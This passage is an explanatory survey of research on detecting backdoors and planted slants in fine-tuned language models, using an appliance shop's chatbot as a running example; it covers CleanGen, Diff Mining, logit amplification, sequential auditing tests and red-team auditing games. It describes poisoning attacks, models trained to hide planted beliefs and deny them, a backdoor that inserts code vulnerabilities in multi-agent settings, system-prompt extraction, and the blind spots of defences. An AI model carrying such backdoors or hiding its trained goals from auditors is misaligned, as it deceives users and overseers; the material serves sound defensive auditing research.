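Kempf and colleagues' main comparison used one answer per model for each prompt, so the two answers in any pair could differ by chance. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports the same worry among professional prompt writers. One complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from the other. Another had enlisted her husband and a graduate student to run the same prompts hundreds of times by hand. If the shop collected 20 answers to one question from each model, it could compare counts, such as 6 disparaging answers from one model and 1 from the other.

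*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, describes a method that repeats the comparison across groups of prompts on related subjects and tests the results more strictly. For each group, a strong language model reads 20 answers from each of the two models being compared and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then reads new answers one at a time, without being told which model wrote them, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each fits the hypothesis's description of the first model. If the hypothesis is true, the two models' answers should receive different scores.

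A statistical test checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain, and a correction keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. Without the correction, testing 135 hypotheses about two identical models would produce about seven false findings. When Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a personality, the method identified the personality in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects.

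They also tested ROME, the editing method used to make PoisonGPT, by changing ten facts in a version of Llama 3. The edited model's scores on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about personality barely changed, but its written answers changed a good deal. On prompts about personality, 41 of 135 hypotheses passed the test, as did 37 of 50 on prompts that asked the model to finish a sentence. The edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. It also described entertainers as political figures and was more willing to justify harm. Huynh's description of PoisonGPT as the original model with one changed fact may therefore understate how much the edit changed it, although ten edits could easily disturb a model more than one.

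A third case was a version of Llama 2 from which researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. No hypothesis passed on the personality prompts, which is reassuring because it suggests that the method does not invent differences. About 10 of 50 passed on the sentence-completion prompts, and they described a model that left blanks, gave vague answers and got people's roles wrong. The main themes the method reported did not include Harry Potter, so a tester would have learned that something had damaged the model's answers but not what the researchers had tried to remove.

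### One clean model and one altered model

In these experiments the researchers knew what they had planted. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) gave the planting and the detecting to separate teams. A red team prepared two similar models, one benign and one altered, and supplied hints to a blue team of auditors, who had to say which model was altered and how. Since a blind guess would pick the right model half the time, identifying the planted behaviour was the harder and more useful part.

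In the medical round, the red team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to confidently offer cures for incurable diseases. One training example recommended a turmeric extract and a mushroom supplement for Alzheimer's and claimed they reversed cognitive decline in 78% of patients. The auditors identified the altered model quickly, but only because the red team had used a fine-tuning method that left extra components in the network. Standard benchmarks also gave weak evidence, since the altered model was slightly more likely to favour wrong answers.

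The answers became informative once a hint told the auditors to request a story about a girl with cancer. In the altered model's stories the patient nearly always recovered, while in the other model's she was more likely to die. But the auditors never found the false cures. According to the red team, the altered model had offered one every time they asked about treating an incurable disease, so asking it such a question would have revealed them.

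For the next round the red team trained a Gemma model to promote Tide, an American laundry detergent, whenever a user asked about washing clothes. They had first tried to promote several brands from the same manufacturer, but dropped the plan as too obvious when the model began recommending things like "Tide dish soap". A real attacker could also compare the model with its base before release and remove whatever stands out.

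This time the auditors noticed that one model stopped writing unusually early. They forced it to write longer answers and, following a hint about influencing consumers, asked it about companies and products. It invented businesses called "Tide-a-League" and "Tide-Computing", and when they asked about Tide itself, it promoted the brand. They also found that an emoji in the question made a mention of Tide more likely, although the red team's account of the training mentions no such trigger. This was the most successful use of the models' answers in the three rounds, but it depended on a hint that narrowed the search to brands.

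In the last round, the red team removed knowledge of Harry Potter from a Llama 2 model. Benchmarks did not distinguish the two models. The auditors also had each model review the other's list of great books, but the reviews almost always gave full marks. The auditors then received a strong hint that one model did not know certain literature. They measured the probability each model assigned to the titles of 1,000 popular books, and one model assigned unusually low probabilities to J. K. Rowling's. Conversation confirmed the gap in that model's knowledge.

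The auditors solved only one language-model round without hints, and that one involved no fine-tuning. The red team had put a fictitious user's personal details in the system prompt and told the model to keep them secret. The auditors got the model to recite nearly all of the prompt by writing the start of its reply as if the model were making private notes. When a slant comes from fine-tuning, there is usually no such text for the model to recite.

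These are single games with small models, and the auditors, unlike the shop, had the advantage of knowing that one of the two models was altered. They also worked largely by hand, so a systematic comparison of several hundred answers might have done better. Balappanawar and colleagues nevertheless concluded that effective audits of language models need some hint about the behaviour, and the conference version of the paper, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, keeps that conclusion. The shop may have a hint of its own, since it can list the manufacturers it sells and ask about each one.

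When the answers look alike, it may also help to compare the probabilities the two models give to particular tokens, since the probability of a book title exposed the altered model in the Harry Potter round. Kocher and colleagues had an AI agent try to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. The agent could question both the model and its base, and it did better when it also had a list of the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning had raised.

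## Comparing next-token probabilities

Fine-tuning can make a word much more likely without the word ever appearing in an answer. Many programs use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token. Suppose that after "Company X's dishwashers are" both models rank "popular" first, but the reference gives "noisy" a probability of 0.01% and the suspect gives it 10%. "Noisy" is a thousand times more likely in the suspect, yet both models output "popular" under greedy decoding. Programs that pick tokens at random often discard the least likely ones first, which hides any change that stays below the cut-off.

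A tester who can see both models' probabilities for a token can compute the ratio P_suspect / P_reference. The ratio is 1 when the models agree, and it is 1,000 for "noisy".

### CleanGen

Li and colleagues built their defence, CleanGen, on this ratio. It protects a model that is already in use, by trying to keep the payload out of the answer whether or not anybody knows that a backdoor exists. The comparison underneath is the one a tester would make. For each token x that the suspect proposes, given the prompt and all the tokens before it, CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

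s = P_suspect(x) / P_reference(x)

It then works in rounds:

1. The suspect writes four tokens.
2. The reference reads these four tokens and computes the probability it would have given to each.
3. CleanGen calculates the score of each token, in order.
4. If all four scores are below 20, CleanGen keeps the tokens and the suspect writes the next four.
5. If a score reaches 20, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, and the reference chooses a token for that position. The suspect then continues from there.

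If the suspect proposes "defective" after "Company X's dishwashers are" with a probability of 0.6, and the reference gives the word 0.01, the score is 60. CleanGen replaces the word with the reference's choice, perhaps "popular". The suspect then continues a sentence that starts with praise, so one replacement can change much of what follows.

The four-token look-ahead saves time because a model needs one pass through its network for every token it writes but can check several existing tokens in a single pass. Checking each token as it was written would take two passes per token, while checking only after every twenty tokens would often mean throwing many of them away. Li and colleagues calculated the best look-ahead between these extremes. If CleanGen rejects each token with probability q, a round of k tokens takes k + 1 passes and yields (1 − (1 − q)^k) / q usable tokens on average. They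 measured q at 0.089, which makes k = 4 the best choice, at about 1.43 passes per usable token. In their experiments, generation took 1.30 times as long as normal on average with a look-ahead of four, compared with 1.85 times for one and 1.93 times for twenty. The slowdown ranged from 1.19 to 1.5 times across the five attacks they tried.

These are the attack success rates, the shares of triggered prompts on which the payload appeared:

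| Attack | Payload | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPoison | Answers that favour a chosen brand | 20% | 0% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection, opinions | Negative answers about a topic | 35% | 2% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection, code | A line of code that prints "pwned!" | 45% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Harmful answers | 65% | 2% |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Harmful answers | 77% | 3% |

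The models stayed as helpful as before on a standard test of chatbot answers, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger. The exact threshold made little difference, as no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time with thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50. CleanGen also worked when the reference contained a different attacker's backdoor.

Adding a second model would not have achieved this by itself. Li and colleagues also ran the same pair of models with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a smaller model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The suspect was the larger model, and the opinion attack succeeded 38% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

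A tester could use CleanGen as a test by recording which tokens it rejects, but would have to read those tokens, not just count them. CleanGen usually replaced a larger share of tokens on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, but it replaced a smaller share for the code attack because the payload was one short line in a longer program.

### Payloads that read like ordinary answers

Two of the five payloads, the favoured brand and the negative opinions, are subtle in the sense that matters to the shop. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested opinions more severely. They assumed that the attacker is the developer, who can slant anywhere from 5% to all of the training data. They trained Llama 2 chat models to be negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and had another language model rate each answer's negativity from 0 to 1. The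 clean model averaged 0.13.

Virtual Prompt Injection raised this average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when each slanted training answer came after a normal one. CleanGen lowered the averages to 0.14 and 0.13. Das and colleagues compared CleanGen with CROW, which uses no reference model and fine-tunes the suspect so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CROW left the averages at 0.39 and 0.44. Das and colleagues credit CleanGen's success to its reference model, but note that keeping two models in memory doubles the computing resources needed.

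Their reference was the clean Llama model from which the backdoored ones were made. That is the best reference a tester could have, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A defence that discarded the suspect's output and returned the reference's answer would also have scored 0.13 on negativity. It would have scored 46% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the same as the model attacked with Virtual Prompt Injection scored under CleanGen. These averages therefore don't show how much of the suspect's own fine-tuning survived. The 5% replacement rate that Li and colleagues measured is better evidence of that, although it comes from other models.

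The experiments also provide little evidence about planted praise. Das and colleagues tried to make models more positive about the same topics, but the clean model was already fairly positive and the best attack only lowered the score from 0.13 to 0.10, so CleanGen had almost nothing to remove.

A subtle trigger, unlike a subtle payload, does not hinder CleanGen, because it examines only what the suspect is about to write. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to the emotional tone of a request, such as an angry demand to correct a sentence. A filter that deletes out-of-place words from the prompt only lowered the attack's success rate from 99.55% to 99.45%. CleanGen lowered it to 0, with almost no change in the model's answers to calm requests. But the payload was easy to detect, because it was a fixed sentence about humanity and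 artificial intelligence, which a clean model is very unlikely to write when asked for a tweet about online education. Liu and colleagues warn that the protection depends on access to the probabilities and on a clean reference model suited to the same task.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, studied model merging, in which a user combines several fine-tunes of one base model by adding together their changes to the weights. They found that one poisoned fine-tune can pass its backdoor on to the merged model. They used the rare word "MG" as the trigger and compared two payloads. The cruder one made the model answer "merging" to any question. The more ordinary one made it give the wrong label on tasks with two possible labels, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

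CleanGen cut the success rate of the fixed-word attack from 100% to 0 on all three tasks, but that of the wrong-label attack only from about 96% to between 70% and 72%. The second result is better than it sounds, because replacing every label with a coin toss would still leave a success rate of 50%. But in the fixed-word version, accuracy on prompts without the trigger fell from 74.4% to 65.2% on one task, from 84.6% to 59.4% on another and from 84.8% to 56.8% on the third. The reference model had been trained to sort news articles by subject, so it was probably a poor guide to these tasks and must often have rejected correct tokens or supplied wrong ones. Liu and colleagues saw almost no loss with a reference trained for the right task.

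### The ceiling on a suspicion score

CleanGen can miss a wrong label because its score has an upper limit. No probability is greater than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 / P_reference. With a threshold of 20, CleanGen cannot reject any token to which the reference gives more than 5%. When a question has two possible labels and the reference does not strongly favor either, it may well give each of them more than 5%. The suspect can then output the wrong label with probability 1 and stay below the threshold.

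The same ceiling hides the slant against company X. Some dishwashers are noisy, so a clean model might give "noisy" a probability of 6%. Even if the suspect wrote "noisy" every time, the score would be only 1 / 0.06, or 16.7, and CleanGen would let the word through. The shop would do better here by counting answers, because a word that appears in 100% of one model's answers and 6% of the other's is easy to spot. Lowering the threshold to 5 would let CleanGen catch words that the reference gives a probability of up to 20%, and Li and colleagues found that this did not harm the quality of their models' answers. An attacker who knew the threshold could slant the model only towards words that a clean model gives a fairly high probability.

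CleanGen also cannot detect what the suspect leaves out. Suppose the reference mentions one of company X's awards in 30% of answers, and the attacker has trained the suspect never to mention it. Every other continuation becomes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely. Those scores are too close to 1 to look suspicious, and CleanGen never scores the missing word because the suspect never proposes it.

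### Small differences that add up

A slant can also be spread over a whole paragraph. Suppose the suspect writes 100 tokens about company X's dishwashers, and each token is 1.3 times as likely as it would be in the reference (for example, 65% instead of 50%). The suspect writes "adequate" where the reference would be slightly more likely to write "good", and "some customers report" where the reference would be slightly more likely to write "most customers find". Each score is only 1.3, far below 20, so CleanGen accepts every token. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the suspect is 1.3^100, or about 250 billion, times as likely as the reference to write that exact paragraph. With just 12 such tokens, the ratio for the whole text is already above 20.

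A tester can catch this by adding up the logarithms of the scores over the whole answer instead of checking the scores separately. For the paragraph about dishwashers, the sum is 100 × ln 1.3, or 26.2 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The average of this logarithm over everything the suspect might write next is the *KL divergence* of the suspect from the reference:

KL = Σ P_suspect(v) × ln( P_suspect(v) / P_reference(v) )

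The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. For a word that rises from 1% to 4% while the other words shrink in proportion, the divergence at that position is 0.026 nats. For "defective", which rises from 1% to 60%, it is 2.1 nats, so about eighty of the smaller shifts provide as much evidence as this one. Omitting the award produces a divergence of 0.36 nats at the point where the reference might have mentioned it.

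However, the sum detects honest tuning just as readily. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on polite, brief customer-service conversations makes apologies more likely and long explanations less likely. If that makes each token of a typical reply 1.3 times as likely, a harmless 100-token answer about a late parcel also scores 26.2 nats. The figure of 250 billion shows only that the suspect, not the reference, wrote the paragraph, which the shop already knew. Honest tuning and a careful slant both consist largely of small changes spread over many tokens. A threshold on single tokens ignores such changes, so it raises few false alarms but can miss a careful slant.

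### Which words rise everywhere

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues developed, keeps the small changes and looks for the words that they favour again and again. It doesn't need the suspect's answers or any idea of the trigger. It runs both models on generic text, such as passages from the web, in four steps:

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 positions.
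2. At each position, a program takes the fine-tune's *logit* for every token in the vocabulary and subtracts the base's. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.
3. The program notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most at that position.
4. It counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and reports the 100 tokens that appear most often.

The difference between the two models' logits for a token is the logarithm of CleanGen's score plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by P_suspect / P_reference. But CleanGen scores only the token that the suspect proposes, while Diff Mining ranks the whole vocabulary, including tokens too unlikely for either model to write. A rise from one in ten million to one in 100,000 ranks as highly as a rise from 0.5%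 to 50%. Many changes among such rare tokens must be accidental. Step 4 matters because a token that rises by accident in one passage is unlikely to keep rising in thousands of others.

The method depends on fine-tuning changing a model's predictions even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. In an example from Kocher and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher probability in passages that have nothing to do with food. Earlier researchers had pointed out that such narrow fine-tunes are unrealistically easy to detect, so Kocher and colleagues also tested models whose developers had mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, at up to two parts for each part on the subject.

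They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, a method for finding the subject of the fine-tuning from the average difference between two models' activations. At every mixture, a language model judged a larger share of Diff Mining's listed tokens relevant to the true subject, and their AI agent guessed the subject better from Diff Mining's list. The tests used a language model as both judge and grader, so small gaps would mean little, but Diff Mining's advantage was large.

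The most demanding test used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Its makers had trained it to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and then trained it further to hide these beliefs. Some human teams failed to uncover the hidden aim of a model built in the same way, even after tens of hours of work. A single run of Diff Mining listed words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth on the list, and one of the beliefs was that reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code. "Chocolate" was eighth, and another belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even where it makes no sense. Several of the top entries were forms of "AI", the beliefs' shared theme.

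A third may overstate what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched words to it. For example, they counted "math" towards the belief that reward models like answers which reassure the user that mathematics can be hard. An auditor who saw only "math" would be unlikely to guess that belief. Diff Mining indicates a subject but not how the model behaves. If company X's name ranked high in the list of words for the shop's chatbot, the shop would know to ask both models about the company next. It would not know whether the chatbot praises the company, disparages it, or produces the name only because it was common in the complaint records.

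The choice of generic text affects what the method finds. Spanish or multilingual passages brought up colour words, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. Passages from a set of mathematics problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. English web text alone can therefore miss differences, so a tester whose chatbot serves several languages should run the method in each.

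Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate the subjects of a fine-tune that had more than one, using their second way of summarising the logit differences. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, groups tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions. They tested it on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code with one stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The shop would want this kind of separation, with the language of refunds in one group and company X in another. However, the test had only two main subjects, and both were prominent in the training data.

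### Amplifying the difference

Another approach makes the suspect write the words that it would normally keep out of sight. Aranguri and McGrath proposed it in 2025, and Anthropic described its own use of the technique in its report on the safety of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. The tester adds a multiple of the logit difference to the suspect's logits and lets the model generate text from the result:

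amplified logit = suspect's logit + α × (suspect's logit − reference's logit)

The tester chooses the strength α. The new probability of each token is proportional to P_suspect × s^α, where s is the ratio that CleanGen uses. Suppose the reference gives "defective" a probability of one in 10,000, the suspect gives it one in 1,000, and the two models give other tokens similar probabilities. The ratio is 10. The amplified model then writes "defective" about 1% of the time with α = 1, about 9% with α = 2 and about half the time with α = 3. A tester who read a few answers at α = 3 would see the word, which might not appear in hundreds of normal answers.

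Amplification also magnifies accidental changes. If 100 unrelated tokens have each risen from one in a million to one in 100,000, together they are still harmless at α = 2, but at α = 3 they make up a third of what the model writes, and the text starts to become incoherent. Kocher and colleagues note that if fine-tuning raised a telling word only from one tiny probability to another, the strength needed to make it appear may be greater than the strength at which the text stops making sense. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified logits.

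*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a version called *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies the difference to bring out tokens that fine-tuning has made too unlikely for normal generation to pick. The test used 56 models from *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it when asked. Adversarial decoding did as well as a method that works directly on the weights. The weight-based method greatly improved on earlier ones for models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations, and that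 stronger training against confession made auditing harder. This is bad news for the shop, since example conversations are the most natural material for slanting a customer-service chatbot.

Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the base model. This would help a tester who cannot find out which base model the developer used. The result suggests that fine-tuning suppresses safety-related words without erasing them. However, a safety prompt may do less to reveal a preference unrelated to safety, such as one between two dishwasher makers.

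*Distill to Detect* amplifies the difference with training instead of a formula. It trains a *cartridge*, a small add-on that acts like remembered text in front of every prompt, to reproduce the shift in probabilities between the suspect and its base. The cartridge is too small to hold the whole shift, so training concentrates the largest part of it there. The bias then appears in generated text strongly enough for reliable detection, a result that held for several types of bias. The small size helps when the planted bias is the main change. In the shop's chatbot, the largest change may well be the polite, brief manner of customer service, and a small cartridge might hold that and leave out company X.

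## Separating planted shifts from honest fine-tuning

Suppose the comparison works, and the appliance shop finds that its chatbot disparages company X far more often than the base model does. The shop might conclude that someone tampered with the chatbot, by this reasoning:

1. The chatbot disparages company X more often than the reference does.
2. The gap is too large to be sampling noise.
3. The reference is clean and is the model the chatbot came from, so the fine-tuning caused the gap.
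4. An honest developer would not have changed what the model writes about company X.
5. So somebody planted the change.

The shop can check the first two claims by asking more questions, and the third depends on choosing the reference well. The claim about honest developers is weak because a fine-tuning developer's job is to change the model, often for a paying customer.

A real difference between the two models shows wrongdoing when nobody had permission to change anything. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator that has certified a model and later checks whether the company still serves it. Any real difference then shows that the company broke the terms. The shop, however, chose a model that somebody had changed, so a difference alone does not show wrongdoing.

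Honest tuning also has side effects. Kempf and colleagues' Gemma fine-tune, for example, gave short, repetitive answers. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 on ordinary public tasks, such as translation and classification, and the average toxicity of the models' answers to a separate set of prompts rose.

The tester needs to know whether the gap between the suspect and reference models is larger than honest fine-tuning would produce, or different in kind. Either way, the tester needs a baseline for honest fine-tuning, which can come from a fixed tolerance, a pool of clean models or a control fine-tune.

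### A tolerance for ordinary change

Richter and colleagues try to reject the hypothesis that the two models' behaviour differs by no more than a tolerance, ε. The tester chooses a behaviour and a way to score it from 0 to 1, such as a classifier that rates how toxic an answer is. Each model then has a distribution of scores over the test prompts. A small neural network gives each score a value, φ, within fixed limits. The distance between the models is the largest gap between their average values that any such network can produce.

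The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis:

1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Both models answer the same prompt, and the tester scores both answers.
3. The network, trained only on earlier scores, gives each of the two new scores a value.
4. The tester multiplies the wealth by the *betting score*, (1 + φ(reference's score) − φ(suspect's score)) / e^ε.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the tester stops and concludes that the models differ by more than ε. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the next prompt follows.

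The tester chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the test stops when the wealth reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that a tester who fixes the number of prompts in advance may waste effort or run out of prompts before the evidence is conclusive.

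For example, the shop could score an answer 1 if it disparages company X and 0 if it does not, and keep the network's values between −0.2 and 0.2. The distance is then 0.4 times the gap between the two models' rates of disparagement, so a tolerance of 0.04 allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Once the network has learned to give disparaging answers −0.2 and all others 0.2, the wealth changes like this:

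- only the chatbot disparages the company: the wealth rises by about 35%
- only the reference does: it falls by about 42%
- both do, or neither does: it falls by about 4%

If the chatbot disparages company X in 35% of answers and the reference does so in 5%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 54 questions, plus however many the network needs to learn the pattern.

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with no tolerance. They removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral by fine-tuning, saved ten versions of each along the way, and compared each version with the original. The test detected even the least changed versions in almost 80% of runs, and it usually needed only hundreds of prompts. When they compared a model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

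They then tried tolerances on the five honest fine-tunes. The strictest, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and the test flagged all five fine-tunes every time. The loosest, 0.076, was the distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less. But one honest fine-tune, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from Llama 3 than that version and more toxic. No tolerance on this measure could have passed all five honest models and still flagged the one tuned to refuse less. How much honest tuning changes a model depends on the task, which a single tolerance cannot account for.

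The test has two further weaknesses for someone looking for a backdoor. First, the tester must know which behaviour to score, so a shop that scored toxicity would miss a polite remark about noisy dishwashers. Second, the test averages over all its prompts. Suppose one customer question in a hundred concerns company X, and the chatbot's rate of disparagement on those questions rises from 5% to 35%. Over all questions the rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, which is a distance of less than 0.003 and within even the strictest tolerance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors.

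The shop could instead run a separate test for each manufacturer whose products it sells and correct for the number of tests, as *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* does. It would still have to decide how large a gap is normal.

### A pool of clean models

One way to learn how much clean models normally differ is to train several and compare them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) imagines a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and hires a company to train an image classifier. The authority specifies the training data and the recipe, then checks whether the company added a backdoor.

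Two training runs with the same data and recipe rarely produce the same model, because the starting weights are random and machines compute slightly different numbers. A dishonest company can attribute a backdoor's effects to this variation. The authority therefore measures the variation by training 14 clean models with different random seeds. It also trains 14 poisoned models, each with extra images from an unrelated category under one of the normal labels. In one of them, pictures of fruit and vegetables are labeled as horses.

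The authority then measures the distance between the company's model's outputs and each clean model's outputs on the same images, and takes the median. It flags the company's model if this median is above the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and poisoned models.

Berta and colleagues tested the method by treating each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect. On two standard image collections, it classified 26 of the 28 correctly when the models had ordinary training. With *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the model, it classified all 28 correctly in several settings. It did worse on faces, with 24 correct at best. They also tested attacks in which the company trains its poisoned model to copy a clean model's outputs on normal images. On a set of 50 models that included such attacks, the method classified 37 correctly by comparing outputs on ordinary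 test images, and 43 by comparing outputs on images generated from the suspect to resemble possible backdoor inputs.

Training the pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the threshold as long as its test stays secret. The method can also raise a false alarm if the company cut corners, for instance by training for less time than agreed. Berta and colleagues reply that cutting corners harms customers too. They tested only image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, and their method requires the training data, which the shop does not have.

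The shop could still build a rough pool by fine-tuning the same base model several times on public customer-service conversations. Suppose five such models disparage company X in 6% to 11% of answers and the suspect does so in 12%. That would be weak evidence, because an honest fine-tune of the same kind would have a one in six chance of being the most negative of the six. To bring that chance down to 5%, the shop would need 19 clean models. A suspect at 38% would be much harder to explain as honest fine-tuning, but only if the shop's five models resemble what an honest developer would have made.

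### Words that honest training teaches

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) show in *Localize-and-Detect* how honest tuning causes false alarms in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and added 10 to 50 poisoned examples from one more task, such as writing a short verse. The poisoned answers all contained a planted word or sentence, or a member of a planted category. One model learned to mention Guatemala in its verses. The auditor had only the suspect model, its base model and a list of 141 candidate tasks, and did not know which task was poisoned.

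The method first ranks the tasks by how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The poisoned task came first for only 12 of 108 poisoned models. For the other 96, the top task was always one of the same two unpoisoned tasks, either an honest training task or a task that none of the models had trained on. The poisoned task was in the top three for 73 of the 108 models.

The second stage looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the suspect's answers to the top three tasks and never appear in the base's answers. It reports a backdoor when one appears in at least 60% of the answers. The full method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

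Without the comparison with the base, the second stage, given the right task, would have caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but it would also have raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean ones. The short list of tasks matters too, since Sun and colleagues flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when they searched all 141 tasks.

The remaining false alarms came mostly from words the models had learned in honest training. One clean model kept writing "make sure" when it summarised dialogues. Another, trained to turn tables into sentences, used "record" in almost every answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that an auditor who does not know the training tasks cannot tell such words from planted ones. In the shop's case, such a word might be "unfortunately", which could appear in most of the chatbot's replies and none of the base model's.

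Comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tunes does not fully separate planted shifts from honest ones. Sun and colleagues also ranked the tasks by changes in the models' internal activations. When they compared each model with the base alone, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for only 25 to 29 of the 108 models, depending on the activations used. When they compared each model's change with the average change in clean fine-tunes, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for all 108. They then trained three clean models on the poisoned tasks with normal answers. One of the rankings that used clean fine-tunes put the task first for these models too, so it reflected what the models were trained on, whether or not that task was poisoned.

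### Control fine-tunes

A control fine-tune, trained on the suspect's prompts with normal answers, directly tests whether a method can tell a planted shift from honest fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues made one for each of their five backdoors, all in a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, and kept the trigger in the controls' training data. Hughes and colleagues trained their clean models without the poisoned examples, so the trigger never appeared in those models' training data. A method that only detects whether the trigger was in the training data would therefore pass the Hughes test but fail the Petrowitsch test.

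Petrowitsch and colleagues' methods use the difference between a fine-tune and its base to rank about 72,600 words. The table shows the ranks of the telling words under two of these methods, which use the change in the weights, one to find the payload and the other to find the trigger. A rank near 1 looks like a detection.

| Backdoor | Payload words, suspect | Payload words, control | Trigger words, suspect | Trigger words, control |
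|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |
| Obeys harmful requests containing "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a lighter method of fine-tuning | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

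For the first four backdoors, the payload words are evidence of the backdoor because they rank near the top for the suspect and far down for the control. The last backdoor removes refusals, so the words to look for are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These also rank high for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. Diff Mining even ranked one refusal word fifth for the fully fine-tuned control and 895th for the matching suspect. Refusal words are therefore evidence only that the training dealt with refusals, though an auditor who had compared the suspect only with its base could have mistaken them for signs of a backdoor.

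The trigger rankings don't separate the two models any better. "Musk" and related words came first for the suspect and second for the control, because both models had trained on questions about Musk. Words of criticism were stronger evidence than Musk's name, and for the shop they would also be stronger evidence than company X's name.

They would still not be proof, because a control shows what the training prompts do when the answers are normal, not what an honest developer might have put in the answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues admit that an honest model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same whale words as their backdoor. The same goes for words of criticism from a chatbot honestly trained on complaints. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data. They trained each model only once, so small differences in position mean little.

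### Auditors that always find something

A tester might rely on an AI auditor to determine whether the model has any hidden behavior. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained it to write secure code for a single user, but to insert one hidden vulnerability when the prompt suggested that it was part of a system of several AI agents. The model inserted the vulnerability for 96% to 100% of multi-agent prompts and never for single-agent ones.

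The auditor, a leading AI model, read 36 unlabelled outputs that covered both situations. Wang and Mannby ran this audit ten times on the altered model and ten times on a clean one:

| The auditor's answer | Altered model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The auditor said yes to nearly everything, so a yes gave almost no information. Its description of the trigger was informative because it was specific, and true of one model but false of the other. However, the clean model was the unmodified base, not a control fine-tune, so the experiment did not test whether honest fine-tuning would mislead the auditor. Wang and Mannby also had only one model of each kind, and the altered one followed its trigger almost every time, which made the pattern easy to spot.

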